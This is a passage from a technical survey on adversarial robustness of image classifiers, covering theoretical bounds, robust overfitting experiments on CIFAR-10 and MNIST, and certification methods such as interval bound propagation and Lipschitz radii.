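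Li and colleagues also considered data on a k-dimensional surface, where k is far smaller than the dimension d of the surrounding space. The network size that suffices is then exponential in roughly k log d instead of d. However, this result covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and ordinary attacks leave it. Their matching lower bound is no more informative in practice, because for MNIST it comes to less than one parameter, ignoring its unspecified constant. This calculation uses an estimate they cite of about 10 dimensions for MNIST and the distance of 0.812 between differently labelled digits.

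### Errors close to typical inputs

A different line of theory starts from the errors that a classifier makes on unperturbed inputs and shows that, in high dimensions, almost everything can be close to them. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, with probability μ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that among all sets of probability μ, a half-space has the fewest points near it. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance r of an error satisfies

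$$\Pr\big(\text{distance to } E \le r\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + r/\sigma\big).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error. For example, if the classifier errs on the half-space where the first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ, it errs on 1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate above zero, and these all lie within 2.33σ of an error.

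This distance does not depend directly on the number of dimensions, but the distance between inputs does. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.1, a typical input is 5.54 from the centre of the distribution, while half of inputs are within 0.23 of an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses these figures to explain how errors can be very close to inputs even when the error rate on random noise is small.

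High robust accuracy on such data therefore requires a very low clean error rate, μ. For 90% of inputs to have no error within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, again with σ = 0.1, the inequality requires μ to be below about 2 in 10 billion, whereas a clean accuracy of 99.9% corresponds to a μ of 1 in 1,000.

These arguments may not apply to natural images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the arguments assume concentrated distributions within each class and a nonzero error on clean inputs. In a concentrated distribution, any set with noticeable probability is close to nearly everything else. If images instead form many tight clusters that are far apart, a classifier can misclassify one whole cluster without having an error near any of the others. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved an early concentration-based theorem for points on the surface of a sphere,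 where the concentration is known exactly.

Ford and colleagues avoided assumptions about natural images by adding Gaussian noise to a fixed photograph. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, so the inequality applies exactly. On five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error that PGD could find was already close to the theoretical maximum. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10 mainly by lowering the error rate on noise. These results are good evidence about noisy copies, but the original photographs are not typical samples of that noise.

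Schmidt and colleagues also object to a concentration result that covers every possible classifier. They argue that such limits apply to human vision too, yet people easily recognise most adversarial images. They add that networks can become robust on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images, and a limit that ignores the training data cannot explain this difference.

### Noisy labels and the law of robustness

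The smoothness of a network, unlike its robust training error, is a property of the whole input space. A small Lipschitz constant L, here for ℓ2 distances, therefore protects training and test inputs alike. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly requires very large models. Suppose n examples have d-dimensional inputs of length about 1, and the labels contain some randomness that the input does not determine. If a model with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than this randomness would allow on new data, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

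$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

With n = 60,000 and d = 100, a model with 60,000 parameters needs an L of order 10. Reducing L to order 1 takes around 6 million parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. It cannot often be near both +1 and −1, so for one of these labels, the probability that it matches the label on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance of matching all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains effectively about exp(p) different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above. The theorem requires bounded parameters and an input distribution that satisfies an isoperimetric inequality like the Gaussian one, or a mixture of such distributions. *Four Extensions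 of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, including models with several outputs.

Bubeck and Sellke tried to apply their law of robustness to real datasets, an exercise they called highly speculative. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and estimated that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed effective dimension.

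The law relates training error to smoothness, and neither of these is robust error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, offer a partial answer. Their Lemma 1 concerns a function f with values between −1 and 1 and states that

$$\mathrm{Gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

- Gap is the average worst-case squared error on new data minus the same average on the training data, where the worst case is over an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ.
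- σ² is the label noise, the average variance of the label once the input is known. It has nothing to do with the σ of the normal distributions above.
- R is the average squared error on the unperturbed training examples.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of f.

Moving a training input by up to ρ changes f by at most Lρ, so the average worst-case training error is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an average squared error below σ², because the noise is unpredictable. Subtracting the first bound from the second proves the lemma.

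With labels of +1 and −1, randomly flipping about 1% of them gives σ² = 0.04. If the function fits the training set exactly, so that R = 0, and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. This lower bound falls to zero at Lρ = 0.2 and is negative, and therefore vacuous, for larger Lρ.

The gap in this lemma measures how much a model loses on new data by memorising random labels. This loss exists in ordinary training too, and the bound is largest at ρ = 0, where there is no attack. The output of f remains consistent around unseen inputs as well as training inputs. If Lρ = 0.1, for example, it varies by at most 0.1 between the centre of any ball and its edge. The lemma therefore does not prove that robust training must leave unseen inputs unprotected.

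More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L that grows like n^(1/d), in line with the general law for arbitrary bounded distributions in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For n = 50,000 examples in d = 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling the dataset would barely change it.

### Upper bounds on the gap

The results so far are mostly about what can go wrong. Other theorems put an upper limit on the robust generalization gap, and the easiest to compute uses uniform convergence, a bound that holds for every network in a class at once. A network with p parameters of 32 bits each is one of at most 2^(32p) possible networks. Robust error is an average of zeros and ones, just like clean error, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each network. Adding up the failure probabilities of all of them shows that, with 95% confidence,

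$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{32\,p\,\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}} .$$

For 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the right-hand side is about 47, or 4,700 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100 points. To bring the bound down to 10 points, the network could have no more than about 45 parameters. More refined bounds replace the count of networks with the VC dimension of the robust losses or with their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses can match random signs. These bounds can be much smaller for classes with limited weights, but Montasser's construction shows why no such bound holds for every class.

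PAC-Bayes bounds don't charge for every possible network. They apply to a network picked at random from a distribution Q that depends on the training data, and they charge for how far Q is from a distribution P fixed in advance. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A standard version for errors between 0 and 1 reads

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

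with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50,000 and δ = 5%, a gap of at most 10 points requires a divergence below about 990 nats. In a network with 10 million parameters, training could then use only 0.0001 nats of information per parameter on average. That is possible if most parameters hardly matter, so a PAC-Bayes bound can be informative for a large network where the count above cannot. Whether it is informative for a particular robust network depends on finding suitable P and Q. The result also covers the average over random networks from Q, and the single network that a developer deploys may be worse.

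Both formulas need the true robust training error. An attack can underestimate it, and the bound on new data then inherits the mistake.

Stability bounds examine the training algorithm instead. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained network's loss on any input, then the network cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of robust training methods, give such a bound for adversarial training with T steps of stochastic gradient descent and a step size that shrinks over time:

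$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} + \frac{2a^2 + n\,a\,b}{c\,(n-1)}\,T .$$

The gap here is in the loss rather than the error rate. The constants a, b and c depend on how sharply the network's output and gradient respond to changes in the parameters, and b also increases with the radius. As the number of training examples n grows, the bound approaches abT/c, where T is the number of training steps, instead of zero. More data therefore cannot make the bound small, and more training steps make it larger. This resembles robust overfitting, in which longer training lowers robust test accuracy, a connection that Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute to earlier work. But b stays positive even when the radius is zero, so part of this limit does not come from attacks. If every underlying constant is 1 and the radius is 8/255, the bound is about 1,400 after 1,000 steps, whereas guessing at random among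 ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3.

With the figures above, none of these training-data bounds is informative for a network of ordinary size. The held-out estimate from the previous section is far tighter, with a margin of 1.4 percentage points.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that adversarial training can lead to benign overfitting in a simplified two-layer vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and computes how much weight to give each one.

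In their model of the data, one patch contains a signal vector μ that determines the label, and the other patches contain only random noise at right angles to the signal. An attacker may change every patch by up to τ. The theorem shows that training drives the robust training loss down to any chosen small value, while

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big),$$

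where d is the number of entries in a patch, SNR is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch, and C is a constant. If C·d·SNR² = 20, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ without an attack and 0.7% when τ is half the length of the signal. For small τ, training proceeds much as it would without an attack. For larger τ, the perturbations stop the network from learning which patches matter. It weights them all about equally and behaves like a linear model, which can still have a low robust error if the signal is strong enough. Beyond that, the guarantee fails.

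A network large enough to memorise its training set can have both low robust training error and low robust error on new data. However, the proof assumes conditions far from those in practice. It requires the dimension d to be at least on the order of N⁴ for N training examples, before logarithmic factors and a further increase for small training losses. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, N⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁸, but a whole image has only 3,072 values. With d = 3,072, the condition would allow about seven training examples.

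The data model also has no label noise, so the theorem does not conflict with the lemma of More and colleagues, whose lower bound is vacuous when σ² = 0. Noise seems to separate the positive results from the negative ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues cite earlier proofs of benign overfitting under adversarial training for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. They also cite a 2024 analysis of regression by Hao and Zhang with the opposite result, in which models that fit non-negligible noise became less smooth and their error under attack rose.

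## Experiments on robustness at training and test images

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to predict the robust generalization gap of an ordinary network, but the gap is simple to measure. An evaluator runs the same attack on the training and test images and compares the two accuracies.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it fully fitted the training set even under attack. On test images, the network was about 87% accurate without an attack and 47% accurate with one. So about 40% of all test images, nearly half of those the network classified correctly without an attack, had a misclassified point in the ball around them.

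The attack found a misclassified point in the ball around each of those test images, so the result is conclusive for them. It is weaker for the training images, because PGD's failure to find an error does not prove that a ball contains none. The experiment therefore shows that resistance to an attack at the training images need not carry over to new ones. It does not test training images whose balls are certified to contain no errors.

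The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images depends heavily on the data. On MNIST, adversarial training gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images and only slightly more on training images. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, which agrees qualitatively with their sample-size theorems.

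### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues tracked robust accuracy during training. They usually trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

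They found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. "Best" is the checkpoint (saved copy of the network) with the highest robust test accuracy, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and ball | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
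| SVHN, ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the first five rows, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the decline around the test images. On ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training a model that others had released, clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points. The 22.8-point drop in robust accuracy therefore partly reflects images that the network no longer classifies correctly even without perturbation. An ℓ2 experiment on ImageNet ended with even lower robust accuracy, 5.2%, although the paper gives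 conflicting radii for it.

Picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set exaggerates the peak somewhat. For 200 checkpoints and 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 2.1 points that holds for all of them at once, so at least 4 of the 8.2 points lost on CIFAR-10 are real. The exaggeration is probably much smaller. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network, its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

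*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) studies a separate failure in training with a single-step attack. Partway through training, robustness to multi-step attacks falls to near zero, while the network still resists the single-step attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals this failure but not robust overfitting, which appears only on images outside the training set and under the same attack used in training.

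Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline in robust test accuracy, and also lowered its peak. Larger networks declined too, but from a higher peak. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network, which roughly quadruples its number of parameters, raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. Adding parameters therefore improved robust accuracy while training for longer reduced it, although both make it easier to memorise the training set. The improvement with size fits Li and colleagues' conjecture that limited expressive power holds back robust test accuracy, but the gain is modest.

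At every network width Rice and colleagues tried, the final network made fewer errors on attacked training images than the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy did. So as training continued past that checkpoint, the network became more robust at its training images but less robust at new ones.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that performs best under attack on held-out images. This lowers clean accuracy only slightly. In the wide CIFAR-10 network, the best checkpoint was half a percentage point less accurate on clean images than the final one.

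Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress credited to newer training methods. One of these, TRADES, penalises the difference between a network's outputs on a clean image and on its perturbed version. Its inventors reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% using ordinary PGD training and early stopping. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

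They then tried several standard ways to reduce overfitting on a smaller network, ResNet-18. Two penalise large parameters, using the sum of their absolute values (ℓ1) or of their squares (ℓ2). Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. The last method added 500,000 unlabelled images after an ordinary classifier had labelled them.

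| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 76.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 77.0% |

(The paper gives two final figures for the ℓ2 penalty. The drop of 8.8 points that it lists fits the lower one.)

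At the end of training, none of the other remedies did better than early stopping. Strong penalties on the parameters removed the accuracy gap between training and test images, but lowered accuracy on both. Only the extra images, discussed mainly in the section on experiments with clean accuracy, raised peak robust test accuracy by much. Even with them, robust test accuracy fluctuated by almost ten points between epochs after training error had settled, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

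At least one training method seems to avoid robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested BETA-AT, a bilevel method in which the attack and the training algorithm optimise different objectives. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 showed the usual decline in robustness, while with BETA-AT the last checkpoint was about as robust as the best one. However, BETA-AT's best checkpoint was only comparable to those of the other methods, so avoiding robust overfitting did not give a more robust network than stopping training at the right time.

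### The radius and the features that classes share

The amount of overfitting depends on the radius used in training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report that on CIFAR-10 the decline is slight at 2/255 and grows as the radius increases to 8/255. Above that, it shrinks again:

| Training radius | Robust, best | Robust, last | Points lost | Share of best accuracy lost |
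|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that these networks lost about the same share of their robustness at each radius. This suggests a simpler explanation for the decrease, which is that networks trained at larger radii had less robustness to begin with.

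Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both cars and trucks. Using wheels helps a network rule out frogs and birds, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. This adds to the loss because the training labels put all the probability on one class. Early in training, when the loss is large, using wheels still reduces it overall. Later, the network can reduce the loss further only by relying less on wheels and more on features specific to cars.

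To test this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images, and averaged these contributions within each class. They measured how similar the averages were for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. At 8/255, the total was 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the average similarity fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. At 16/255, the total fell only from 17.5 to 8.4. In one example, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint used only the curved roof and misclassified the attacked image.

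They also proved a version of the argument for a linear model with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares another. Above a certain radius, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though giving them some weight would make the model more likely to classify correctly under attack.

For real networks, most of this evidence is correlational. The use of shared features falls at the same time as robust accuracy, but both declines might result from memorising the training images, which Wei and colleagues also describe as part of the process.

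### Hard training images and forgotten test images

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each. They then used PGD to attack each network, as it was at its most robust epoch, on all 50,000 training images. They call an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

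| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 (18.0%) | 19,385 (38.8%) |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 (10.4%) | 21,899 (43.8%) |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 (3.4%) | 19,610 (39.2%) |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 (3.1%) | 16,397 (32.8%) |

MobileNet-V2 is a small network designed for limited hardware, and the two WRN architectures are much larger. The larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, so most of the images that the smaller networks cannot learn are not simply corrupt or mislabelled. The smaller networks apparently cannot represent the features needed to classify these images robustly.

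According to Lee and Chung, a network that continues to train on these hard images can reduce its loss on them only by memorising accidental patterns, which makes it less robust on other images. They prove this for a two-layer network that they assume cannot use the feature that identifies the hard images. They do not show that real networks have this limitation.

Lee and Chung provide more direct evidence with distillation experiments, in which they change the labels and observe the effect. In distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. The experiments used two teachers from a single training run. The teacher from the most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while the one from the last epoch made it worse.

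A teacher's own robustness did not predict the result. A model with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack counted as a bad teacher, and one with 56.94% as a good teacher. The teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images mattered more, because only a confident teacher pushes the student to fit them. Wei and colleagues argue instead that distillation helps because probabilities spread over several classes preserve shared features. The two explanations are compatible, but only Lee and Chung's explains why a highly robust teacher can do harm.

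Lee and Chung also looked at the test images on which a network loses its robustness between the best and last checkpoints, which they call the forgotten set. The network still classifies more than 95% of these images correctly without an attack, but almost none of them under attack. The low robust accuracy is unsurprising, since they selected the images for their loss of robustness. The high clean accuracy shows that, for most of these images, the network still classifies the image itself correctly and has lost only the consistency of its predictions within radius ε of it.

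### What a small gap can hide

The gaps reported for recent training methods are much smaller than the roughly 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues found. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on the same architecture. Its own method, HICAT, makes a network rely less on misleading image backgrounds. AWP perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training, and CFA adjusts training separately for each class. The table shows these three methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each training accuracy is the sum of the published test accuracy and gap.

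| Method | Training images, PGD | Test images, PGD | Gap in points | Test images, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HICAT | 64.7% | 61.9% | 2.9 | 54.6% |
| AWP | 64.7% | 57.8% | 6.9 | 51.9% |
| CFA | 68.2% | 57.9% | 10.4 | 51.9% |

HICAT and AWP were equally accurate on attacked training images, so the difference in their gaps between training and test accuracy comes entirely from the test images. AWP and CFA were almost equally robust on test images, and CFA had the larger gap only because it fitted the training set better. A small gap by itself is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since even a network that failed on every attacked image would have no gap.

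All three newer networks also misclassified about a third of their training images under PGD, so they do not meet the condition of being robust at every training example. The network of Schmidt and colleagues had almost no such errors, so part of the reduction in the gap since 2018 comes from fitting the training images less closely.

The gap is larger on harder datasets. Across the eight methods, it ranged from 3.1 to 15.7 points on CIFAR-100 and from 8.7 to 19.7 points on ImageNet. Luo and colleagues measured these gaps with ten steps of PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. HICAT's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was seven points lower under AutoAttack. HICAT is also far from the most robust published model. One of Lee and Chung's teacher models reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracies on the training set are hard to find for models at that level.

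### Distance from the training images

Robustness also varies between the test images of a single network. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often on images farther from the training set. They measured distance in a network's internal features, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that a late layer computes for image x. The distance of a test image x from the training set is then

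$$D(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big\|h(x)-h(x_i)\big\|_2,$$

where x₁ to x₅ are the five training images whose features are closest to those of x. Zhang and colleagues sorted the test images into groups by D, attacked those that an adversarially trained network classified correctly, and calculated the success rate in each group.

The trend appeared on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. It also held when the features came from a network trained in the ordinary way, so it is not specific to the features of the network under attack. On CIFAR-10, averaging over as many as 1,000 neighbours instead of five made little difference.

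Comparing whole datasets gives weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between training and test images from a low-dimensional map of the features. They also calculated an average distance on a common scale.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Successful attacks | Divergence | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.4% | 0.046 | 0.423 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 9.7% | 0.119 | 0.399 |
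| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 37.9% | 0.571 | 0.672 |

The divergence ranks the three datasets in the same order as attack success, but a random order would match one time in six. The average distance reverses MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack radius was also three times as large on MNIST as on Fashion-MNIST, which alone might explain the higher success rate on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the 37.9% success rate is probably too low. It implies a robust accuracy of 54%, but Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a PGD attack that reduces the same model's accuracy to below 50%.

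The trend within each dataset is more convincing, but it is still a correlation. A test image may be far from all training images because it is unusual, such as a car seen from below. The network may also classify such an image with low confidence, so that a small change alters the prediction. The image being unusual would then explain both its distance from the training images and its vulnerability. A better test would add training images close to the distant test images and check whether robustness on those test images improves.

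### Digits with a grey background

The altered MNIST digits described earlier come closer to an experiment, because Zhang and colleagues chose the change themselves, replacing each pixel value x with αx + β. Besides the certified-trained network, they tested one that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially with a radius of 0.3. In the table, background brightness is calculated from α and β and runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

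| α, β | Background | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeed within 0.3 | Attacks that succeed within 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7, 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
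| 0.7, 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Multiplying all pixel values by 0.9 shrinks the distance between any two digits by the same factor, including digits of different classes, so an attack with the original radius succeeds more easily. For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues also report the success rate of attacks within 0.9 times that radius (last column). For the change in contrast alone, the success rate then drops from 75.2% to 15.2%, so most of the apparent loss of robustness in that row came from the smaller distances.

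This does not explain the row below. Adding β shifts all pictures equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged, yet with β = 0.05 the success rate is 82.5% even within the smaller radius. The certified-trained network behaves similarly with the same α and β, as its success rate falls only from 86.35% to 80.7% when restricted to the smaller radius.

Background brightness may explain these failures, although feature distance does not, as noted earlier. During training, an attack within 0.3 could raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most. If the background starts at 0.1, the same attack can raise it to 0.4, which is brighter than any background would have been during training on black-background digits.

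In the adversarially trained network, attack success rates rise with this maximum brightness: 9.7% at 0.30, 15.2% at 0.32, 52.3% at 0.34, 75.2% at 0.35 and at least 93% from 0.40 upwards. This order holds for every combination of α, β and attack radius in the table. The certified-trained network, whose training covered backgrounds up to 0.1, shows the same pattern. Attacks succeed on 4.35% of digits at 0.12, about 29% at 0.15 and 86.35% at 0.20.

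These networks may therefore work like the classifier on the number line, whose threshold of 0.35 classified every training ball correctly but left the next input vulnerable. A network that treats any pixel brighter than about 0.33 as ink could resist every attack on the original digits and still fail on slightly grey ones. A threshold of one half would protect both, because an attack within 0.3 can make a background of 0.1 no lighter than 0.4 and white ink no darker than 0.7. Robust training on black backgrounds does little to favor that threshold. This explanation depends on most pixels being nearly black or nearly white, and photographs have no single brightness level that plays the same role.

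These results do not contradict any certificate, because the original digit's certificate covers further changes to an altered digit only within the radius left after the alteration, and Zhang and colleagues did not compute certificates for the altered digits. They acknowledge that their alterations fall outside the set of perturbations that the training methods were designed to resist.

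## Certificates computed on test inputs, and the accuracy given up for them

Methods for certifying a test image suit different norms and take different amounts of time, and one popular method gives guarantees that hold only with high probability.

### Bounds from intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside a network with a range. Mao and colleagues demonstrate it on a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between −2 and 2. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so its output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting this from 2 puts y between 0 and 2, which proves that y is never negative for these inputs.

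For a classifier, the verifier bounds the difference between the predicted class's score and each other class's score. If every difference stays above zero, the label cannot change anywhere in the ball. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The method suits the ℓ∞ norm because an ℓ∞ ball is a range for each pixel value. For an ℓ2 ball, the verifier would have to start from a much larger box. Mao and colleagues point out that this box contains every possible image when the ℓ2 radius is 1.

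IBP often gives ranges that are far too wide because it ignores how neurons' values are related. Take y = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with the same inputs. Both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, so IBP gives y a lower bound of −1. But the first output reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2 at once, and y never actually falls below 1.

### Complete verification

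Branch and bound removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron becomes linear once the sign of its input is fixed, because it then outputs either zero or the input itself. Three cases cover every input in the last example:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so y ≥ 1.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = 3 − (x₁ + x₂) ≥ 1.
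- If both are positive, y = 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 3 − 2x₁ ≥ 1.

A verifier tries a quick bound first and splits only the cases where that bound is too loose. A complete verifier continues until it has proved every case or found an input with a different label, so with unlimited time it always reaches an answer. Neurons whose sign stays the same throughout the ball need no split. Each of the others can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly.

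Splitting can make a large difference to the result. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list two published certified accuracies for the same CIFAR-10 training configuration at ε = 2/255: 51.35% with fast bounds alone and 63.24% with complete verification. But verifying one group of their own CIFAR-10 networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

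Time limits also explain why Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of every PGD-trained network as "≈ 0". Each entry is based on ten unsuccessful attempts, like those described earlier for CIFAR-10, and is not evidence that the images are vulnerable. At 1,000 seconds per image, testing all 10,000 images would have taken 116 days. If the ten images were typical, ten failures imply only, with 95% confidence, that the verifier could certify at most 26% of images within the limit.

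Such networks are hard to verify because many of their neurons can switch sign. Mao and colleagues estimated that, on MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with EDAC, a newer adversarial method, has about three times as many neurons that switch within the ball as one trained with IBP.

### A radius from the input's own margin

The abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues used Lipschitz constants to check a fixed radius, but the same bound also gives each input a radius of its own. Let F be the network's list of class scores, y the predicted class, and L a limit on how far the whole list can move, in the ℓ2 norm, per unit of change in the input. Brau and colleagues give the certified ℓ2 radius as

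$$R(x) \;=\; \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The √2 is there because a change can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. Suppose L = 1 and an image's two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.5. The margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.354, or about 90/255, so the image has a certificate at the common radii of 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255.

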